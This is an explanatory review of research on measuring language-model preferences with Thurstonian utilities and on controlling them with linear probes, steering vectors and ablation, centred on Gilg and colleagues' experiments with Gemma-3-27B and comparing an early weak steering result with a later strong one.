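# Causal interventions on preferences in language models and how much control they give

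## Preferences, interventions and how control is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one word-piece at a time. Chat assistants and software agents built on these models make choices, such as which of two tasks to do, whether to accept a gamble, or what to recommend. A model offered the same pair of options many times often picks the same one, and its choices across many pairs form a rough ranking. Researchers can alter a model by changing the numbers it computes while it processes a text, or by retraining its weights, the fixed numbers that it uses to compute them. In experiments on preference, researchers find something inside the model that is associated with favouring an option, change it, and count how many choices change.

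Interest in changing models' preferences is partly practical. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the risk from AI systems depends on their inclinations as well as their abilities, and they propose inspecting and rewriting those inclinations directly. This would require changing the intended preference by a predictable amount without affecting the rest of the model. Whether that is possible has to be tested, and the results differ a good deal from case to case.

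### What counts as a preference

In this literature, a model prefers one option to another if it consistently chooses it. For example, a model prefers writing a poem to sorting a list if it picks the poem clearly more often when repeatedly made to choose between the two. This doesn't show whether the model enjoys poems or feels anything at all. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as dispositions to choose so that they can study behaviour without first settling whether AI systems are conscious.

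Economists separate what people say they want from what they pick, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. Authors draw the line in different places, which causes some confusion. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two described outcomes it would prefer and call the answer a stated preference. Wang and colleagues use the same label but reserve "revealed" for designs in which the model must then carry out the task it picked. By that standard, the choice a model makes when told it controls a runaway trolley is not a revealed preference, because the model has no reason to think the choice is real. The stricter standard suits studies of how agents will behave at work, but a looser one is enough for comparing interventions. From here on, a revealed preference is what a model favours as shown by the options it picks when made to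 choose, and a stated preference is what it says it favours, for instance when it rates an option out of ten.

The values a model states can differ from the choices it makes, and the size of the difference depends on how the questions are asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 24 models' abstract rankings of 16 values with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When both had to be two-way choices, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and only its firm answers counted, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained. A forced choice produces a winner even when the model has little preference, so some of the choices that an intervention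 overturns may have been near-ties from the start.

A preference also differs from a fact about the option. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ice cream, which a system may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). The two are easy to confuse in practice. If a model likes mathematics problems and avoids harmful requests, any internal signal for "this is a mathematics problem" will predict its choices rather well without being an evaluation. One way to tell them apart is to keep the option fixed and change the model's tastes, for example by instructing it to play a character who hates mathematics. An evaluative signal should then change, while a purely descriptive one should stay the same. The test is imperfect because the instruction also changes the context.

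### From choices to utilities

Pairwise choices are awkward to work with, so researchers convert them into one number per option, its utility. Most of the work described here uses or adapts the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, then showed models two at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They usually ran each prompt ten times to estimate the probability that the model would choose each option.

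The statistical model behind the conversion is Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the model picks whichever option draws the higher value. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two variances sum to 1, the formula shortens to P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB).

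A model might have utilities of 0.8 for writing a poem, 0.3 for fixing a bug and −0.7 for sorting a list. The gap between the poem and the bug is 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the model should pick the poem in roughly 69 of 100 trials. The gap between the bug and the list is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.84 for the bug. The gap between the poem and the list must then be 1.5, which gives 0.93 for the poem. That prediction would fail if the model usually picked the list over the poem while still preferring the poem to the bug and the bug to the list. Its preferences would then be circular, and no three utilities could reproduce them. Good predictions on comparisons left out of the fitting are therefore evidence that the model's choices are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with model size, and that circular triples fell below 1% for the largest models.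 Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change any prediction.

500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to query repeatedly. The procedure starts with a random set of pairs, fits utilities, and then picks new pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. It refits the utilities after each batch.

Every pair has to appear in both orders. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both at $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which the format gives the model no way to state, and averaging the two orders turns it into the expected 50–50 split. Across many models, averaging also improved the fit on unseen pairs, which supports their interpretation.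 Wang and colleagues instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related but has a logistic curve in place of Φ, and add a constant for the pull of the first position. Controlling for order matters even more when testing interventions, because a change that only made the letter "A" likelier would look like a large shift in preference if the favoured option were always listed first.

### Four operations on activations

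The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the values inside the network as it processes a particular text, and h stands for the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token.

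A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some quantity of interest:

prediction = w·x + b.

Here x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A preference probe reads the model's activations without changing the model. To build one, researchers record activations while the model processes many options with known utilities, choose w and b so that the predictions are close to those utilities, and test the predictions on options not used in the fitting.

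Steering does. It adds a fixed vector v while the model runs and leaves the weights as they were:

h → h + c·v.

The steering coefficient c sets the strength and sign of the push. Gilg and colleagues express it as a fraction of the usual length (the norm) of the residual stream at that layer, so 0.05 means a push one-twentieth as long as a typical activation vector. Others multiply a raw vector of arbitrary length, so a coefficient of 5 in one paper may be a weaker push than 0.05 in another. When two options share a prompt, an experimenter can use contrastive steering, which adds the vector on the tokens of one option and subtracts it on the tokens of the other. The usual summary is the swing, which is the probability of choosing an option at the positive end of steering minus the probability at the negative end.

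Ablation removes a direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h → h − (h·v)v.

The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v, and the subtraction removes that amount. For example, let h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights v and no constant gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with c = 2 moves h to (4.2, 2.6), where the probe gives 4.6. Ablation moves h to (1.44, −1.08), where the probe gives 0, and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

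Activation patching replaces the whole vector with one recorded in another run:

h in run 1 → h in run 2.

In activation patching, an experimenter might show a model the same two tasks in opposite orders, copy the activation at one token and layer from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer flips. If it does, that activation carried information that later layers use to choose. Patching has the advantage of using a vector the network produced, but it is imprecise because it also copies everything else stored at that token.

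### Where the steering vector comes from

The weights of a probe can also be used as a steering vector. Another common choice is a difference of means, computed by running the model on texts that show some property and on matched texts that lack it, then subtracting the second set's average activations from the first's. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a reason to favour this method. It proves that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the activations of each text lacking the property, brings them closest on average to those of the matched text, measured by squared distance. If d is the difference within a pair and m is the average of those differences, the expected squared distance between d and a candidate vector v equals the scatter of d around m plus the squared distance from m to v. Only the second term depends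 on v, and it is zero when v = m. The proof concerns distances between activations and doesn't directly show what the model will choose, but the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model give some evidence about behaviour. On questions about refusing requests, for example, mean-difference steering reached 90% accuracy on the target behaviour, compared with 80% for steering with a classifier's weights.

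Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply a third kind of vector. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers give a direction, or feature, a label such as "generosity" based on the texts on which it is most active. They can then add that feature's direction to the residual stream or set its activity to zero. The labels are hypotheses, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that neither an interpretable feature nor an accurate reconstruction guarantees that the feature has any effect on the task.

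In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues steered a language model by using a separate classifier to push its activations towards a chosen attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find steering vectors, with a separate search for each target sentence. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors by subtraction instead, a method they called activation addition. They subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model processed a new prompt that began "I hate you because"; the continuation turned affectionate. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, up from about 2%. A parallel project used probes to push models towards true statements, "representation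 engineering" followed later in 2023, and in 2024 contrastive activation addition replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs. Newer methods train the intervention itself, and some vary its strength from token to token. By October 2026 Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines.

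### What each result can prove

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about preference, but not whether the model uses that information. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three increasingly strong findings: the probe works on new data like its training data, it still works when the experimenter deliberately changes the inputs that the probed quantity depends on, and the model bases its decisions on the signal. Only an intervention tests the third.

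A direction that predicts a model's internal state well can be much less effective at steering its behavior. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions for making Llama-3.1-70B call its tools less often on mathematics problems. A probe separated the two relevant kinds of internal state perfectly, but adding it as a steering vector left average tool use at 1.235. The mean-difference vector, scaled to the same length, reduced it to 0.235, while a probe trained on shuffled labels left it at 1.755. The perfect probe therefore had some effect, but much less than the mean-difference vector, which required no training. Work on preferences shows a similar gap. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, could read from a small Gemma model whether a gain or loss had been settled, but pushing along that direction did not reliably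 change its bets. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists further examples from several fields, along with a report of the reverse, a direction that steers without being decodable.

Successful steering is stronger evidence, but it shows only sufficiency. If adding v makes a model choose A, then v is sufficient to produce that choice in that setting, but the model may ordinarily make its choices by another route, or by several at once. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding one direction reliably switched the language a model writes in, while removing it was sometimes disruptive but did not fully erase the model's information about which language to use. Steering may also push activations into states that no normal text produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises this concern about both steering and ablation, and recommends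 testing them with many prompts and proper controls.

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour. Later layers can rebuild a direction removed at only one point, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes its direction at all 80 layers of the model under study and repeats the procedure with a random direction. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data but preserved the behaviour under study, which shows that the behaviour can persist through a real disturbance to the model. When ablation clearly fails to disrupt a behaviour, the direction may play no part in ordinary choices, or it may play a part that other directions can take over.

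### Five questions for every case

These distinctions raise five questions about any claim to control a preference. One is how large the effect is. The swing is the natural measure, but it doesn't show how strong the preference was beforehand. Turning a 55% choice into a 45% one takes a shift of only 0.25 on the utility scale above, while turning 90% into 10% takes about 2.6. A large swing on near-ties is therefore less impressive than the same swing on pairs with a clear favourite. The effect should also exceed that of a random vector of equal length.

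Someone who wants to read a model's values from its activations needs the direction to be necessary, because activity along a direction that the model does not depend on may disappear while the preference remains. The direction does not have to be necessary if the goal is only to change the model's choices.

Control is also judged by its selectivity. An intervention is selective (some authors say surgical) when it changes the targeted preference and little else. Unintended changes are called spillover, and they go unnoticed unless somebody measures them. Yang and colleagues give the broadest recent picture, with 15 measures that include fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training). Their targets were concepts for the model to express in its answers rather than preferences, and they tested only two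 Gemma-2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. On both models, no activation-steering method beat a written instruction on the target without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect on the target and the side effects. Prompting is therefore a hard baseline to beat for anyone who hopes to edit values with a steering vector, although it lacks steering's adjustable strength and reveals less about the mechanism.

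Transfer is how well the control works outside the conditions that produced the vector, such as with new options and topics, other wordings, other characters the model might play, or other models. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from one set of prompts and then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors often still had the intended effect, but their side effects tended to be worse, with answers less fluent and less relevant to the question.

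Finally, the model has to stay coherent. A strong enough push along almost any direction makes the text incoherent, and well before that point the model may refuse, ramble or fail to follow the answer format. Experimenters usually drop the answers they cannot parse and compute the choice probability from the rest. This is reasonable when they drop few answers, but when they drop many, the remaining answers may be unrepresentative, and a swing of 0.8 in their choice probability is weak evidence of how the vector changed the model's preferences.

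## Finding and steering a preference direction in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues had the instruction-following version of Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks, fitted utilities to its choices, trained a probe to predict those utilities, and steered the model with the probe's weights. With suitable steering, Gemma did the task the researchers steered it toward about 99% of the time. An earlier report by the same first author, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used nearly the same method on the same model and moved choices by only about 17 percentage points. The gap between these figures is useful for judging how much to rely on any single steering result.

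### Measuring what Gemma prefers

The options are 6,000 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots, drawn from five collections: real user queries (WildChat), short instructions (Alpaca), competition math problems (MATH), harmful requests (BailBench), and queries that bring two values into conflict (STRESS-TEST).

Each trial gives Gemma two tasks, labelled A and B, with the instruction "Choose one and complete it". Gemma must begin its answer with the label of the task it picks. Because it then does the task, these choices meet Wang and colleagues' stricter standard for a revealed preference.

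The researchers showed Gemma each pair of tasks in a random order and fitted Thurstonian utilities to its choices. The resulting ranking is stable. In the earlier report, which used 10,000 tasks from the same five sources and about 15 comparisons per task, three repeat runs with new random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first set. (A correlation, r, is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.) Mathematics and fiction tasks rank high, and harmful requests rank low. In the later study, the lowest-ranked tasks included requests for help with bribing disgruntled employees and faking videos of satisfied customers.

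### Predicting preferences from activations

To build the probe, Gilg and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations while it processed one task at a time, with no mention of a choice. They took the residual-stream vector at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message. Because each task was processed alone, its score cannot depend on the task it is compared with. This partly answers a reader of the earlier report, who wondered whether the probe was picking up which text was "likely to be the focus of the next part" of the answer, since the recordings included no second task that could have been the focus instead.

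They chose the weights w and the constant b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖².

Here μᵢ is the utility of task i and xᵢ is the model's activation vector for it. The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second penalises long weight vectors, and α sets how heavily. The penalty is needed because each activation has 5,376 entries and the fitting set has only 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, ordinary regression can match every utility exactly, including the noise, and then predict poorly on new tasks. The researchers used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept the last 1,000 for testing. The exact value of α hardly affected prediction on the validation tasks, where r was 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 with α at 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544.

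Layer 32 of 62 gave the best predictions. Other tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's came within 0.01 of the end-of-turn token, while an average over the task's tokens did noticeably worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the second model in the study, the last token before the answer worked slightly better than the end-of-turn token.

On held-out tasks, the Gemma probe's predictions correlated at r = 0.867 with utilities from an independent round of choices, accounting for about three quarters of the variation in utility. To test whether the probe had merely learned which topics Gemma prefers, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only to 0.834. Qwen's correlations were higher, at 0.943 on held-out tasks and 0.872 on unseen topics. The earlier report also found r = 0.915 on GPT-OSS-120B,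 an open model from OpenAI, so Gemma is not the only model with a linear signal for task preference.

Performance looks more modest on single choices. The earlier Gemma probe, with r = 0.86, correctly predicted the model's choice in 77% of task pairs. The ceiling was about 87%, because the fitted utilities are a noisy summary of the choices.

To test how much a probe could predict from a plain description of the task, Gilg and colleagues fitted one to the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder, which turns a passage into a vector summarising its content. Both language-model probes beat the encoder, and by more on unseen topics. How impressive this is depends heavily on the choice of encoder. The first version of the work used a very small one, with 22 million parameters, which reached only 0.35 on unseen topics against 0.82 for Gemma. After a reader objected that this was hardly a fair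 comparison, the author tried the larger encoder and found that it came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma, before any instruction training.

So a good description of a task is probably enough for a probe to reach a correlation of about 0.6 on unseen topics, which leaves the gap between 0.6 and 0.83 to explain. That gap may arise only because instruction training teaches a model to gather a fuller description of the request at the boundary token, a possibility that the author raised and the same reader accepted. But the encoder probe also learns from Gemma's utilities, so it may pick up some evaluation of its own, which would make the baseline too strong. Comparing correlations cannot settle which of these is happening.

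### Tests that change the taste and keep the task

A better test keeps the tasks the same and changes what the model likes. The simplest way is to put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task. The earlier report did this for eight subjects that were not topics in the probe's training data, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject had one favourable prompt, one unfavourable prompt and six new tasks. For every task, the author measured how much the prompt changed the rate at which Gemma chose it and how much it changed the task's probe score. On tasks about the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95, and Gilg and colleagues report that this holds on both Gemma and Qwen. Across all tasks in the earlier experiment, including those unrelated to the prompt, the correlation was 0.65.

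The 0.95 slightly overstates how well the probe works. Half of the prompts praise the subject and half disparage it, so the points fall into two groups, and a probe that got only the direction of each change right would score well. A harder test repeats the full set of pairwise choices under each prompt and fits new utilities. These barely correlated with Gemma's usual ones (r = 0.11), so the prompts had substantially changed its preferences. The original probe, applied with unchanged weights to activations recorded under the new prompt, predicted the new utilities at r = 0.63 and got 66% of pairs right. That is well below 0.86, but a probe that had learned only Gemma's usual preferences would have scored near 0.11.

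The next test used prompts that conflict with the type of task. For example, the prompt "You hate cheese" preceded a mathematics problem about cheese, so the stated dislike of the subject opposed the model's usual preference for mathematics. On the targeted tasks, changes in probe score still correlated with changes in choices (r = 0.86). A second design used pairs of opposing prompts. One prompt in a pair states a love of cheese and finds mathematics tedious, and the other reverses the two. Both prompts mention both topics, so a signal that only tracked whether a task matched something in the prompt should respond about equally to each. Across 48 such conditions, the correlation was 0.88.

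The most fine-grained test changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the character either is fascinated by something, such as TED talks on AI, or finds it painfully dull. The researchers scored 50 tasks under both versions and checked which task's score differed most. On Gemma, the target task, which matches the edited sentence, had the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons, where chance would give fewer than one. In the earlier report, the target came second in the other four, behind a similar task. On Qwen, the target came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem.

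The comparison is between a stated liking and a stated dislike because Gemma already strongly preferred some of the target tasks under a neutral biography, which left little room for an added liking to raise that preference further. The same ceiling appears in the steering results.

These tests rule out a probe that tracks only topic, but they are less able to separate "the model favours this" from "the text describes someone who favours this". For a model that is playing the person described, the two may be the same. Gilg and colleagues go slightly too far when they argue that a probe reading only descriptive features should not respond to the one edited sentence. That sentence states an attitude to a named subject, and a capable text encoder can detect that a passage is favourable to TED talks without having preferences of its own. In fact, an instruction to lie was enough to reverse the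 encoder probe's scores for true and false statements.

Two results count against the purely descriptive reading. A prompt that professes a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese doesn't settle how to treat a mathematics problem about cheese, but the probe's scores still matched how Gemma resolved the conflict. When the prompt made Gemma play a cruel character, the Gemma probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, while the encoder probe, applied to the same conversations, did not.

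The probe also separated true statements from false ones without being trained to. With 500 statements in each group, the group averages were about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. The text encoder separated them about as well, so this result adds little evidence that the probe tracks evaluation in particular.

### Steering the choice between two tasks

After the prediction tests, Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choice. They returned to the two-task prompt and used contrastive steering, which pushes the activations on the two tasks' tokens in opposite directions. At c = 0.06, each push is 6% of the average activation norm.

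They first looked for the layer where steering has the largest effect. At each of 20 layers, they injected the direction of a probe fitted at that layer, with c = 0.05, and measured the swing. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, was largest at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. They treat layers 17 to 26 as the window in which the direction controls choice. The best layer for prediction is later, at 32, so the steering vector comes from a separate probe at layer 23 rather than the one behind the headline correlations.

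The researchers regard the probes at different layers as measuring a single axis. The evidence for this is good from about layer 26 onwards, where a probe from any layer predicts well at any other. Probes from layers 2 to 17 point almost at right angles to those from layers 29 to 59, and layer 23 falls between the two groups. The steering vector can reasonably be considered closely related to the best probe, but validating one does not fully validate the other.

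The main test used 150 pairs of tasks, with each pair run in both orders and steered in favour of each position. Among trials in which Gemma chose a task, the probability that it chose the steered one rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. Steering with a random direction of the same length had no effect, so merely disturbing the task tokens does not explain the result. Refusals, which this probability excludes, stayed near their unsteered rate.

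The 0.01 and the 0.99 are a single finding, because pushing one task down and the other up is the same operation whichever task is called "the steered task". Once both positions are pooled, the value at −c must therefore be one minus the value at +c.

However, the pooling makes the 0.99 more informative than it looks. The push is towards each task in a pair in half of the trials, so half of the pushes go against Gemma's natural choice. Even if Gemma chose its natural favourite every time the push was towards that task, it must have chosen the other task in about 98% of the remaining trials, which near-ties cannot explain. On the utility scale, moving a choice probability from 0.01 to 0.99 takes a shift of about 4.7, compared with 2.6 for moving it from 0.10 to 0.90.

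The results for different kinds of task pair support the same conclusion. The researchers balanced the test set for harm, with pairs of two harmless tasks, two harmful tasks, or one of each. Gemma ordinarily avoids harmful requests, so the mixed pairs should contain some of its clearest preferences. Steering controlled its choices in these pairs about as well as in the others.

Steering only one of the two tasks had a similar but weaker effect. Some weakening is expected when one task is steered instead of two, but negative steering had much more effect than positive steering. In pairs of harmless tasks, strong enough negative steering on one task made Gemma choose the other almost every time, while positive steering gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that positive steering saturates because Gemma already values most ordinary instructions highly. If so, contrastive steering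 on everyday tasks works mainly by making one option unattractive.

The researchers report that the pairs they used to choose layer 23 overlap with the test pairs. They chose the layer using 50 pairs from the same pool of 1,000 test tasks. Two pairs appear in both sets, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contain at least one task from the earlier set. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if all 38 had been perfect successes, the other 112 would still have to average nearly 0.99 to produce the overall figure.

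The choice of coefficients is a more serious concern. The first sweep stopped at 0.05, and the researchers added the 0.06 endpoint after looking at the results on the 150 pairs and checking coherence, so they call the range exploratory. The effect measured at the endpoints may therefore be somewhat inflated, and testing a coefficient fixed in advance on new pairs would give a fairer estimate. But the choice of endpoint seems unlikely to explain a swing this large, because a random direction at the same strength has no effect.

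The steering direction's success does not establish that it represents preference, because a vector that made one task more salient, so that the model treated it as the one to respond to, could also decide the choice. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the direction represents mere compliance with a prompt, but they accept that these do not rule out every explanation based on salience. The tests with cheese and biographies suggest something closer to evaluation, although they examined the probe's readings, not the effects of steering. The reader who raised the concern about the focus of the answer proposed having the model select one of two statements, with no task to do, and checking whether the method finds the pattern in those choices just as easily. If it did, the direction would look less specific to preference.

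Two further results limit the claim to control over Gemma in this setting. Removing the direction leaves almost all of Gemma's choices unchanged, and a pilot of the same steering on Qwen failed even though Qwen's probe predicts better than Gemma's.

### Why the first attempt moved choices by only 17 points

The first version of the experiment also used contrastive steering on task tokens. It used 300 pairs that looked balanced, with Gemma choosing task A between 20% and 80% of the time. The strongest effect, at 3% of the activation norm, shifted the probability of choosing A by about 17 percentage points. Random directions averaged a shift of −0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the effect was real. However, the author called it weak and listed "Why are steering effects modest?" among the open questions.

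| | First attempt | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the steering probe | 31, the best for prediction | 23, the best for steering |
| Token where the probe reads | start of the model's turn | end of the user's turn |
| Test pairs | 300 that looked evenly balanced | 150 balanced for harm |
| Coefficient at the reported effect | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Effect on choice | about 17 points | from about 0.01 to 0.99 |

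If the 17 points are a change from the unsteered rate in one direction, the full swing would be roughly 34 points, since steering worked in both directions. That would still be only about a third of the later figure.

The difference is most likely due to the layer, though this is an inference that does not appear in either report. The earlier experiment steered with the probe from layer 31, and its report names no other layer for the injection, so the direction was presumably injected there too. In the later sweep, steering was effective at layers 17 to 26. The two experiments also chose layers differently, the first by how well the probe predicted utilities and the second by how well steering changed choices.

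A larger coefficient alone would probably not have made the first attempt work, because the effect peaked at 0.03 and the model lost coherence beyond 0.05. The later experiment steered at layer 23, where an automated judge still passed about 90% of the answers at 0.10. It could therefore use larger coefficients, and steering also had a larger effect at a given coefficient.

The first report also describes steering Gemma while it rated single tasks, using 200 tasks and three answer formats. Steering on the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect on these stated preferences. Steering on the token that opens the model's turn had a clear effect in two of the three formats, and moved ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". This difference would make sense if, by layer 31, Gemma had already moved most of the information it needed from the task tokens to the turn boundary.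 A later patching experiment, which located the choice at the end-of-turn token from about layer 28, fits this explanation.

The selection of pairs may also have contributed. The author pooled both orders when picking evenly balanced pairs, so a pair in which Gemma always chose whichever task came first would count as 50–50 and pass the filter. On such a pair, the push has to overcome a strong position bias, and a small change in the tasks' appeal would not change the answers. It is unclear how many pairs were like this. The remaining differences, in the token and the set of tasks, look less important because the two probes predict almost equally well.

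The gap between predicting and steering found with tool use also appears for other properties. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, ranging from a trained probe to a plain difference of means. At the probe end of that range, steering for truthfulness had almost no effect. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness scored only 0.596 as a probe, where 0.5 is chance, but steering with it still changed the model's behaviour. For sentiment, the directions that steered most strongly were good probes but not the best ones.

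Those experiments varied the direction, whereas the main suspect in the two task-choice experiments is the layer. But ridge regression has a similar range of directions built into it. With utilities and activations measured from their averages, and the activations of all tasks stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀμ.

When α is very small, ridge regression is close to ordinary regression, which gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot. When α is very large, w points along Xᵀμ, the sum of all activations weighted by their utilities. This is the counterpart of a difference of means. Gilg and colleagues found that a twentyfold change in α altered their predictions by less than 0.01. If preferences behave like truthfulness and sentiment, the same change could alter the steering effect by much more.

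The 17-point result was thus a poor estimate of how strongly this kind of direction can affect Gemma's choices, even though the experiment had a sound control and an accurate probe. When steering has little effect at a layer chosen for prediction, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Stronger evidence requires testing a range of layers, and ideally several ways of fitting the direction.

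## What the Gemma direction does not control, and what else it changes

Gemma can make almost all of its usual choices without the preference direction, even though adding the direction at layer 23 is sufficient to decide a choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the model's activations and offered the same pairs of tasks again, the model gave the same answer on 98 to 99% of them.

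### Removing the direction

The researchers removed the direction at every token, at one layer or several. They sampled three answers for each pair, took the most common one, and checked whether it matched the unaltered model's most common answer. Agreement was between 0.98 and 0.99 at every layer they tried. Those layers include layer 23, where steering works best, so the high agreement isn't merely due to removing the direction after the model has used it.

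As a control, the researchers separately removed each of five random directions, which lowered agreement to between about 0.75 and 0.96. This is odd because removing a random direction normally does less damage than removing the one under study. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, removing random SAE features from Gemma-2-9B flipped 1% of its outputs. Removing features that mattered only to a truth probe flipped 6%, and removing features that the probe shared with the model flipped up to 27%.

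Gilg and colleagues favour the reading that Gemma's choice depends on many directions, so the model can still choose without the preference direction, while removing a random direction may disturb some of the others it uses. The model plausibly has backups, but this reading does not easily explain why removing a random direction would do more harm than removing the preference direction. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine between them (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically about 1/√5376, or 0.014. Removing a random direction therefore takes very little from each direction the model uses, which should have little effect if the choice is spread over many of them.

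They also mention a weaker reading, that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, whichever direction it is. They say the data are consistent with this, and that ruling it out would require removing several directions together. But each random ablation also removed just one direction, and the one with the largest effect changed about a quarter of the choices, so the number of directions removed cannot explain why removing the preference direction had less effect.

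Another explanation, which does not appear in the paper, is that the random directions overlap with a very large component of the activations. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, describe the middle-layer states of a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as dominated by a single direction. Suppose that Gemma's activations are similar, so that

h = m + s,

where m is a large part that is much the same for every text, and s is a smaller part that carries the content. Removing a random direction subtracts a vector about 1.4% as long as h. If m is fifty times as long as s, that is about 70% of the length of s, which is a serious disturbance. The probe's direction would mostly avoid m, because a component that never changes cannot help to predict which tasks the model prefers, and the ridge penalty discourages putting weight on it. Removing the probe's direction would then be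 gentler for reasons that have nothing to do with preference. One test would be to replace the component along each direction with its average value instead of zero, which would leave m in place.

The control used for steering does not contradict this. A random push of 6% of the activation norm, about four times as long as the vector that a typical random ablation removes, had no effect on the average chance of choosing the steered task. But that average would also stay the same if the push flipped as many choices towards the steered task as away from it, whereas the ablation experiment counted every flip.

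The vector they removed may also have been the wrong one for testing necessity. Let c be the vector Xᵀμ from the ridge formula, which measures how strongly each entry of the activations varies with utility. After the removal of a vector w of length 1, what remains of c is

c − (c·w)w,

and this is zero only if c and w lie along the same line. In ridge regression they generally do not. For example, let c = (3, 1), and suppose that the two entries are uncorrelated and the first has four times the variance of the second. Ordinary regression then gives weights along w = (0.6, 0.8). Removing w leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is more than half as long as c, so later layers could still recover information about utility from the activations. Removing c itself would leave no linear relation between utility and the activations at that point, which makes it a stricter test.

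Steering may override choices that do not normally depend on the preference direction partly because the push is so large. An average direction carries about 1.4% of the activation norm, while contrastive steering at 0.06 opens a gap of 12% between the two tasks. If tasks ordinarily differ along the preference direction by only a percent or so, steering creates a much stronger signal than Gemma ever meets in normal text. In the terms of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Gilg and colleagues have good evidence of a control handle but, so far, little evidence that Gemma's ordinary choices depend on it.

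### Other directions that carry preference

The researchers next looked for backup directions in recorded activations from layer 32. They removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that direction too, and repeated. The later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on new tasks from the same mixture of topics, but they failed on topics left out of training, where the average correlation collapsed after the first removal. Several directions therefore predict preference within familiar topics, but only the original one generalises to new topics.

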